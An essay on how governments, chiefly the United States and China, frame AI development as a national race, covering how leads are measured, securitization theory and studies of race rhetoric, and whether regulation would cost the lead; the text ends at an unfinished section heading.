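# The national race for AI leadership and its effects on privacy, access to information and security at home

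## What national AI leadership means and how it came to be called a race

Governments, above all those of the United States and China, describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that their country must win. Politicians also use this description when they argue about their own countries' laws. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, a reporter asked US President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, agreed that AI needed "some guardrails", but said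 that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat".

Trump answered the reporter's question about American companies and rules by talking about China. This reasoning is referred to here as the *race argument*, the claim that a country must adopt or drop some domestic policy because otherwise a rival will take the lead in AI. It depends on the *race frame*, the description of AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the others lose. Both assume that somebody can tell who is leading, which is harder than the speeches suggest.

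### What a country can lead in

AI leadership means a country is ahead of others in AI, but the term is vague unless the speaker specifies what the country leads in. Politicians and analysts commonly mean one of five things.

Most headlines concern model capability, meaning how well the best systems perform. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts while it processes *training data*, the text, images and records from which the model learns. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some developers keep their models *closed*, meaning that the parameters are private and customers can use the model only through a website or app. Others release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American and Chinese developers have mostly made different choices. *Why China's AI bench is harder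 to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes an American frontier occupied largely by three companies with closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and a Chinese field of dozens of developers in which open weights are common.

Comparing only the computing power used to train models can suggest a far larger American lead than capability tests show. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. It estimates that the Chinese company Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirty-third as many, to train Qwen3-Max, released that September. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. On its capability index, the two models scored about 147 and 145, a difference well within the margin of error.

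A country with weaker models can still lead in adoption, the extent to which people and firms use its AI. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers rent access to models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put its traffic at about 85 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That figure is an imperfect measure of adoption, because it excludes use by companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because cheap models attract heavy use. But it shows that many developers are content to use models that aren't the best available.

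Military use is the measure outsiders know least about, because armed forces do not publish how well their systems perform. Tests of hacking ability, discussed below, are a partial substitute. A government with no frontier model can still lead by setting rules. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, changed how companies far outside Europe handle personal data, and Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* describes the EU's approach to AI as an attempt to repeat that success.

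Different countries can lead on different measures of AI, even within a single report. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the United States ahead in the number of models (50 to 30) and in private investment, and China ahead in research publications and robots. Some organisations combine such measures into one national ranking, which hides these differences without resolving them. Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined these rankings and found that one of them, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave ten indicators equal weight. Having a national AI strategy counted for as much as the share of people using the internet, so a government could move up the ranking by publishing a strategy.

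### From strategy to race, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, alongside its uses in industry and defence. That September Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Russia has not produced a frontier model since, but his remark presented AI leadership as all-or-nothing, which the Chinese plan had not done explicitly.

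In February 2019, Trump signed the first American executive order on AI, titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told federal agencies to prioritize AI research and to give researchers more access to government data and computing resources. The order also listed the protection of privacy and civil liberties among its principles. Its tone was fairly mild, and it did not suggest that the country had to choose between leadership and civil liberties.

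In 2022 the United States turned to *export controls*, legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. With its allies, it has since cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls were aimed abroad, but on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump turned to domestic rules with an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told officials to find and undo any policies agencies had adopted under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that stood in the way of American "dominance", and to write an action plan within 180 days.

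That same week, DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that cost less to use than comparable American systems. Within days, it set off a sell-off that cut about $1 trillion from the value of US technology shares, by Gul's figure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked Americans into the space race, and Trump called it a wake-up call. The alarm had some basis. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead, interprets Epoch's index as showing that lead shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to only about 3 when R1 appeared.

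The European Commission joined in with its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The plan includes publicly supported computing centres, better access to data and simpler application of the EU's AI rules. Two months earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over.

The American action plan followed on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It contains more than 90 federal actions, in three groups: speeding up innovation, building data centres and the power supply for them, and leading in diplomacy and security. Its authors compare the contest to the space race, and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. That sounds like foreign policy, yet much of the plan concerns life inside the United States:

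- Agencies are to look for federal rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them.
- When agencies hand out AI-related money, they are to consider how heavily a state regulates AI. This stops short of *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law, for which the White House would ordinarily need Congress.
- The government is to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of what the plan calls ideological bias, and is to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.
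- Federal bodies are to build large scientific datasets for training, encourage open-weight models, and test frontier models for national security risks.

A month later China's State Council set different kinds of targets in its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into factories, clinics and government offices. The council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. On paper, then, the two governments are not pursuing quite the same goal. Scott goes further and doubts that there is any finish line. The space race had events that everybody could recognise, such as a person on the moon, whereas AI improves continuously and researchers do not agree on what "general" intelligence would be.

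By the autumn of 2026 the rivalry was shaping domestic debate in both the United States and China. On the Sunday that Trump answered questions in Ireland, with President Xi Jinping due at the White House later that month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use the technology against China's political and ideological security, spoke of mass-produced "political rumors", and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make hacking easier. Trump treated the competition as a reason to go easy on AI companies, while Chen treated it as a reason for vigilance over what circulates at home.

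### How far apart the two countries are

The United States is well ahead in the newest figures. In early December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 28 per cent fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Two months earlier, China Daily had reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had narrowed to about 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

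The two percentages do not establish that China fell that far behind in eight weeks. They may not measure the same thing, and Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), considers the new version fairer because people now want models for long, difficult tasks. If so, the older tests had made Chinese models look better than they were for some time. But new American models also came out that autumn, and the ranking alone cannot separate their effect from that of the new tests.

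Other evaluators express the gap in months, which is easier to grasp, though the method takes some explaining. The US government's testing centre for AI, CAISI (2026), treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θᵢ, each question *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. From a large table of right and wrong answers, CAISI works out the abilities that fit best. The lag is then the age of the American model that first reached the Chinese model's ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, that was GPT-5, and the lag was about eight months.

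DeepSeek's own figures implied two. The difference comes from the choice of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a published set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 96 for the best American model in the comparison. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to published questions, deliberately or not, so the unpublished test deserves more weight. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which limits how far it could have tilted them.

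Epoch AI, which has no such affiliation, arrives at a similar number. Using data through the end of 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap seems to have shrunk since then. SCSP cites scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, both released in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals roughly four months. This conversion is approximate because progress comes in jumps.

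Kimi K3 also shows how much a model's standing depends on the task. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September, newer models had pushed it from third place to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking. British and American government testers had already found in July that it was far behind at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

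The United States appears to lead in model capability, by four to eight months on broad tests in the first three quarters of 2026 and by more on long or specialised tasks. The lead has probably grown since. These tests cover only released models, and China is ahead in some kinds of use. Speakers can quote 3 per cent to alarm an audience or 28 per cent to reassure it, but neither figure shows what would be lost if a privacy law or a safety test caused a month's delay.

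### The race at home

Privacy, access to information and security at home are all at stake in these arguments. Models learn from data, much of it about people, and some politicians and companies contend that a country with stricter limits on collecting that data will fall behind. Access to information covers which AI systems people can use and what answers those systems give. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models, it listed censorship, along with security flaws, as a possible risk to consumers and to US national security. Security covers protection from foreign attack as well as people's safety from criminals, faulty AI systems and their own government's surveillance.

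Theories of foreign relations mostly deal with the competition's effects abroad, such as which state gains power, whether rivals arm in response, and whether agreements between them can hold. A good account of those effects may be a poor guide to what the competition does at home. Even if Trump was right in Ireland that a slowdown would have let China catch up, an American would still want to know whether the systems that companies released in the meantime were safe to live with, and who had been allowed to check.

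## How governments describe AI development as a race

Trump's reply in Ireland moved the subject from business regulation to national security. Political scientists call this step *securitization*, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They asked how people come to treat something as a threat, leaving aside whether it was real. The theory suits the AI race because a speech about the race can influence its audience whether or not the rival is about to win.

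### Securitization, step by step

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale. Some issues never reach politics. Others are ordinary political business, which parliaments debate, fund and pass laws on. At the far end are issues that people consider so urgent that the usual procedures no longer apply. An issue gets there in four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, takes it up.
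2. The speaker describes a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. The story typically includes a point of no return and a way out.
3. An audience whose consent matters accepts the story. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".
4. With that consent, the government breaks rules that would normally bind it, for instance by keeping secrets or limiting rights.

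At a Washington event hosted by the news site Breitbart in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. If China pulled away, he said, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). According to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026), he added that even American military spending would no longer be enough to protect the country.

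The first two steps are easy to find. Bessent is a senior minister, although his department handles money and not weapons. He describes the United States itself as under threat, and "no day after tomorrow" almost literally describes a point of no return. His way out is to win. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June he had already called a Chinese lead the country's biggest risk on AI. That ranks a foreign lead above any harm an American system might do to Americans.

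Bessent made a securitizing move, but some people in his audience who had the power to reject it were doing so. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, after years of offering tax breaks to attract them, because residents objected to the electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring developers who want state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy prices and environmental protection, among other things. Developers also need local approval before the state's environment department will review their applications.

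The fourth step fits least well. Trump has directed similar warnings largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down, so the implied request is that legislators leave the builders alone. Senator Ted Cruz made the request openly in 2025, saying the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) as an example of the race story being used as a political tool. But in textbook cases of securitization, a government does more than usual, and declining to regulate an industry is normal politics in Washington. The theory applies more clearly where officials use the race to justify removing a protection people already have or moving a decision out of public view.

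It also applies differently in China, where a province cannot easily answer Chen Yixin's warning about "hostile forces" the way Pennsylvania answered Bessent. When an audience has little power to reject a warning, observers have trouble telling whether it accepts the warning or is only staying silent.

### The language of news reports and national strategies

In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how often AI is described as a competition. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, and marked every such description. They used a broad definition that included "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and rivalry between companies. They then sorted the descriptions by whether they were used to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise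 the competition frame itself.

The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national plan. The plan therefore cannot have started the talk of competition, though some of the early articles may have been about competition between companies. Most writers used the frame to explain. The Americans who most often used it to urge a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense, while those abroad came from the French and Russian governments. Technology companies and the Department of Defense stand to receive money if listeners agree, which is a reason to examine their claims carefully but doesn't make them false. CSET's sample also leans towards people who think about defence, because it includes Defense One, a publication for that audience,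 and it contains nothing in Chinese.

National strategies indicate what governments believe the race requires at home. *Global AI race* (2018), from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, compares those of France, the United States and China, and describes the three countries as sharing an ambition to lead but disagreeing about nearly everything else. President Emmanuel Macron called the availability of data a key advantage in the race. He wanted companies and public bodies to pool their data, with the state as a trusted third party, but insisted on protecting personal data. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can", and left privacy out of its White House summit on AI. China's ministries set detailed technical targets, including one for consumer drones to hold themselves steady to within 0.005 degrees by 2020.

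Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach made a fuller comparison, which added Germany, in "Talking AI into being" (2022). They found that the four governments told strikingly similar stories. All four said that AI was inevitable and would disrupt everything, that other countries were already moving, and that national leaders therefore had to step in. But the governments imagined very different societies as the result. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a national strategy makes the future it describes more likely, because the government puts money behind it.

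Stefka Schmid and her co-authors asked whether the strategies describe an arms race at all. In an arms race, each state acts as a single unit, cares mainly about security, gains only what its rivals lose, and treats the technology as a weapon. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise how they checked 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU against that picture. It fitted badly:

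- The writers of the papers wavered between treating AI as a contest with one winner and expecting gains for everyone. The Americans leaned towards the first, and the EU, with some exceptions, towards the second.
- They described networks of companies, universities and agencies, organised differently in each place, where an arms race would have states acting alone.
- They wanted prosperity and prestige as well as security.
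- They kept the meaning of AI open. Weapons do appear, including "killer bees" in Chinese documents, but AI is far more often a key technology for the whole economy.

Schmid and colleagues prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", meaning competition for technological supremacy among parties that also cooperate. They suggest that politicians may speak of an arms race to protect a leading position or draw attention to a skills shortage, and that researchers and companies appeal to nationalism to secure funding. Governments could cooperate across borders but rarely do, according to *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a note from PEASEC, Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt. The strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, well before the American action plan of 2025.

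In a related project, *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) followed the language over a longer period. They analysed the setting, characters and plot of official documents, beginning with 15 Chinese policy documents. The setting was mostly economic competition, with some confrontation where national security came up and a good deal of cooperation on standards and research. The other characters were vague, as Chinese officials hardly ever named the United States or the EU and wrote instead of "major developed countries". But the plot was ambitious, and a 2018 white paper on standards called for China's AI industry to "seize the lead". From this, Lambach and colleagues concluded that AI was "not fully securitized" and thought a spiral of mutual fear very unlikely.

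Three years later, the same researchers were less relaxed in a study of all three powers, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026). They found that the American and Chinese documents pointed towards an intensifying race, while the EU was closer to a bystander that hopes to write the rules. They also suggested that governments may compete partly for status. Evidence that a country is safe will not satisfy it if it wants AI leadership because great powers are supposed to have it.

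Most of these studies treat "China" as the name of a competitor. Kerry McInerney objects to this in "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024), arguing that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racist imagery of an Asian menace and the idea of a clash of civilisations. On this reading, a Chinese lead alarms people in a way that an equal lead by another rival would not. McInerney interprets the language but does not count how often it occurs, so the paper can't show how much of the race talk is racialised. It also identifies a harm within the United States, where language that presents a whole civilisation as the threat can bring suspicion on Chinese American researchers.

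### How a claim about the race becomes its own evidence

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe a loop in how governments talk about AI. Somebody claims that the country is in a race, and officials use the claim to justify spending, restrictions or a new institution. Officials then cite these measures as proof that the race is on, and the cycle repeats. Liu and Widder based this on a comparison of how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, users of Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

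Nvidia designed the H800 chip to be weak enough to sell to China under American export controls, and DeepSeek trained its model on H800s. A US House of Representatives committee treated the result as a leak in the controls. Its members accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them, and asked whether restricted chips were also reaching China through Singapore. DeepSeek's success with the weaker chip became a reason for more controls.

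Xinhuanet accused the United States of trying to "strangle" Chinese industry. It wrote that DeepSeek had shown that export controls could not hold Chinese AI back, and that sanctions push Chinese companies to innovate on their own.

Users of Zhihu and Reddit were less interested in national triumph. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users largely discussed Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

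The outcome mattered little in the official readings of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have credited the controls and kept them. When it succeeded, they asked for stricter ones. Reasoning that supports the controls whatever happens deserves suspicion, but it does not prove that the controls were a mistake. Investigators can determine whether chips reached China through Singapore, and if they did, closing that gap would be sensible. Liu and Widder write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", but their comparison supports the more modest claim that people can fit the same object into opposite stories about who is winning.

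The argument for spending is circular in the same way. Before January 2025, investors, electricity planners and officials had largely accepted that better AI comes from ever more computing power. That belief led to spending on data centres, which then seemed to confirm it. R1 should have cast doubt on it, because DeepSeek had needed a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals used. Instead, US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made more energy and faster construction even more necessary. They may have been right, since cheaper AI can attract so much new use that total demand rises. But it is hard to think of a result that would have led them to ask for fewer data centres, and people living beside the data centres, as in Pennsylvania, never agreed to the premise.

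### Country rankings

Governments that describe AI development as a race can draw on numbers from regularly published rankings. *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* (2019), written by Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, assumes a race in its title. It compared China, the EU and the United States on talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware, and ranked the United States first.

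A table that ranks countries on AI can enter politics in a few steps. An analyst chooses the indicators and adds them up. An official cites the country's rank, or its shrinking lead, when asking for money or lighter rules. The money goes towards whatever the indicators count, such as patents or research papers. The country's score then rises in the next edition, and a rival government sees that it has slipped. China's planners have been reading tables of this kind. Lambach and colleagues found comparisons of paper and patent rankings in both the State Council's 2017 plan and a 2021 white paper on standards.

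Ranking countries favours the race frame. If two countries each double the number of AI specialists they train, both are better off, but neither moves up, because a rank shows only who is ahead of whom. Rankings therefore leave out the gains for everyone that Schmid and colleagues found in the strategy papers. The choice of categories matters too. Once an analyst counts available data as a national strength, a law that limits data collection starts to look like a weakness, even if no one has shown that it slows AI development.

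A government that cites a ranking may have been influenced by it, or its officials may have decided what they wanted first and then looked for a ranking to support it. The Chinese documents are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show how much influence the rankings had.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further than any of these studies in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), arguing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. His core argument, which also appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), starts from the premise that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He contends that the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China talks about AI or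 develops it. In his account, the actual race is mainly between American companies, and many people who promote the story gain from it through investment, permissive rules and influence.

AI company leaders also describe AI development as a race, and they can profit from that description even if they sincerely believe it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that OpenAI has used the race to argue against specific rules, including limits on the use of copyrighted material. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies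 developing advanced AI first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China is also plausible if it concerns only the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first. The Chinese strategies described above focus more on factories, hospitals and standards. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but they worried that the United States could provoke it into starting.

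"Fiction" is too strong a word for the wider rivalry, however. Scott traces the race idea to Western winner-takes-all capitalism, but Chinese officials have been writing about seizing the lead since at least 2018, and Xinhuanet celebrated R1 as a model that came out of nowhere and left the Americans following. American officials also seem to have meant what they said, though they may have misjudged China. Axios journalists who spoke in confidence with President Biden's senior officials reported that every conversation came back to China, and that the officials were blunter in private than in public. If they had invented the threat to win a public argument, they probably would not have kept it up in private.

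Most scholars who dislike the word "race" still accept that there is a rivalry. *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (Diehl and Lambach, 2022) argues that the competition is clearly recognisable but is not a classic arms race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), divides it into two contests with different rules and stakes. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) describes several overlapping rivalries in areas such as nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending could bring in countries that the usual two-country account leaves out.

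In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks questions that the claim "whoever wins AI wins" leaves unanswered: which capabilities the country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination.

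Calling AI development a race has practical consequences at home. People will accept unusual measures during a race because races end, but a rivalry over a broad technology may go on for decades. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, compares AI with electricity and telecommunications. Countries don't win or lose technologies like these in the way they would a race. If a government suspends a privacy rule until the AI race is over, and the race has no end point, it has in practice repealed the rule.

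### Does the language cause the policy?

None of these studies can show whether race language changes what governments do. Counting words shows that officials talk about a race and adopt certain policies, but not what they would have done if they had talked differently. Rivalry with China could easily produce both the speeches and the policies, in which case less combative speeches would change little. Or officials may want a policy for some other reason and describe AI development as a race because that persuades people.

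Reading the texts also takes judgement. Chinese officials so seldom named the United States that Lambach and colleagues had to decide from context when "competitors" meant Americans. All three read the same documents and revised their categories until they could apply them to the rest, but another team might have judged China's position to be more hostile or more friendly. Published strategies are also written for an audience, and the Axios conversations suggest that governments may be franker elsewhere.

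Some scholars would reply that the causal question is too narrow. Lambach and colleagues distinguish between an approach that treats political stories as tools leaders use to win support and one that holds that stories shape what leaders can imagine doing. On the second view, race language matters most when nobody notices it, because a slower or more cooperative policy never comes up for discussion. That may well be true, but it is very hard to test because the evidence would be proposals that no one made.

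A few comparisons suggest that a government's talk of leading in AI does little by itself to determine its policies. France, the United States and China all spoke of leading in 2018 but treated personal data quite differently. Trump's 2019 and 2025 executive orders both used the phrase "American Leadership", but the first was mild and the second set out to remove rules.

American deregulation is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that the race language came before the policy. In May 2018 Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, defended a hands-off approach to AI in the opening of the summit report, citing free markets, economic growth and the American worker. By 2025 Cruz was defending much the same approach as the way to beat China. That is the order one would expect if the policy came first and the race argument was added later to support it. One case is not proof,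 and in 2018 the administration was already describing military AI as a contest with China and Russia. A historian with access to the drafts and emails could find out which reasons persuaded the decision-makers, which further word counts cannot show.

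## The claim that regulation would lose the race

Even if American officials wanted light regulation first and added China as a reason later, the reason could still be a good one. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri tests it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* without debating whether AI development is really a race. Abiri's target is the belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win, which the article names the "Regulation Sacrifice". That belief rests on three premises:

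1. A lead in AI lasts long enough to be useful.
2. Rules slow a country's developers appreciably.
3. The security that the country gains from extra speed exceeds the security it loses by dropping the rules.

The argument holds only if regulation slows developers, the rival doesn't catch up at once when developers gain time, and systems released early do no more harm than the rival would have done. Abiri considers all three premises false. The evidence is more mixed, largely because the answer depends on which rule is at stake.

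### The case its defenders make

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech, which Abiri quotes, Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance and to capture foreign data. Together, these remarks make a serious case that a country could lose the lead by restraining its own companies, even for good reasons, and still leave its citizens unsafe, because the strongest systems would then belong to governments that accept no such restraint.

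Defenders can add that falling behind would be a worse mistake than repealing a safety law too early. A legislature can pass the law again, but a country that falls behind may never recover, especially if AI systems come to do much of the research that improves them and a lead of months begins to grow. On this view, defenders only have to show that a particular law might cause the country to lose the race, not that it would.

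The most concrete part of the case concerns state regulation. In November 2025 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He warned in the same post that China would otherwise easily catch up. A developer normally releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. States also differ in their definitions, deadlines and enforcers. For example, California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

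But that example also shows the limits of the complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three states' laws, finds that they share most of their structure, including published safety plans, reports on new models and penalties for violations. A company that has written a safety plan for California has done most of the work for New York. The patchwork is a heavier burden where states regulate different things or contradict each other, and for small firms, which have fewer lawyers. Either way, the complaint supports one national rule rather than no rule, and it doesn't depend on competition with China.

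### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against the first premise is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Those figures come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index and are now out of date. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis's index showed a gap of 28 per cent. That index uses a different and harder test, so the numbers do not form a single trend, but the gap clearly had not closed.

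The evidence supports Abiri more when the American lead is measured in time. Estimates for most of 2026 put it at four to eight months. American companies have held the frontier without a break since 2023, but foreign competitors have matched each new level of general ability in well under a year. The lead is fairly durable for a government that wants its companies to sell the best product every year, but it gives a government only a few months to use a new capability before anyone else has it.

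A short lead could support either side of the argument. Abiri argues that trading permanent safety for temporary speed makes no sense when advantages disappear in months. A defender of the claim that regulation would lose the race could answer that if the lead is only six months, a rule that delays development by three would halve it. Much therefore depends on how long rules actually delay development.

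### Whether rules slow developers

A rule that delays each release shortens a country's lead once, while a rule that slows progress itself keeps shortening it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a compulsory test holds back every new model by two weeks while the company keeps working on the next one. The lead falls to about five and a half months and stays there. If a rule instead cut the pace of progress by 5 per cent, the country would lose about 0.6 months of its lead each year, and all of it in ten years, provided the rival kept up its own pace.

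Much of what American legislators have proposed would not delay a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, developers would publish a report on a new model before or when they deploy it, and large developers would undergo a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Both would take staff time, but developers would not have to wait for permission. The exception is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, with renewals. That would use up a large part of a four-to-eight-month lead for the company affected, but only if releasing the model might be disastrous.

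Abiri argues that rules need not hold companies back, and cites research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. The comparison is loose, because car makers had decades to adapt to emissions standards, while AI developers release models every few months. Abiri also writes that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the United States attracts by far the most private investment in AI and has no general federal AI law.

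California is a closer test because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, and its law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. The three companies finished the year well ahead of their Chinese competitors. They might have been further ahead without the law, but a severe slowdown is hard to reconcile with that result. China also regulates its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and put them through security assessments, and DeepSeek produced R1 under those requirements.

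The second premise can still be true of some regulation. If officials took six months to license each model, the United States would lose its current lead almost by definition. But the laws that American politicians have attacked are much milder.

### Whether speed is worth the lost protection

Abiri disputes the third premise, arguing that a country that drops its rules on AI is among those harmed in the near, medium and long term. In the near term, dropping rules on disclosure, liability and the labelling of AI-generated material makes hacking and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, it removes checks that keep biological weapons from small groups. In the long term, companies race to build systems they cannot control.

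Defenders of this claim can fairly reply that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. If a criminal can download a capable open-weight model from abroad, restrictions on American companies protect Americans less than they appear to. But this objection applies only to some rules. One of the checks Abiri lists is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, where a supplier looks for dangerous sequences before shipping. The race is no reason to drop this screening, because it works the same way whichever country's model the customer used and takes no time from AI developers.

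The Trump administration also does not accept the third premise in its strongest form, that every month of speed outweighs any reduction in risk. If it did, Trump would not have signed an order in June 2026 inviting developers to submit frontier models for federal security review before release.

### How companies came to use the argument

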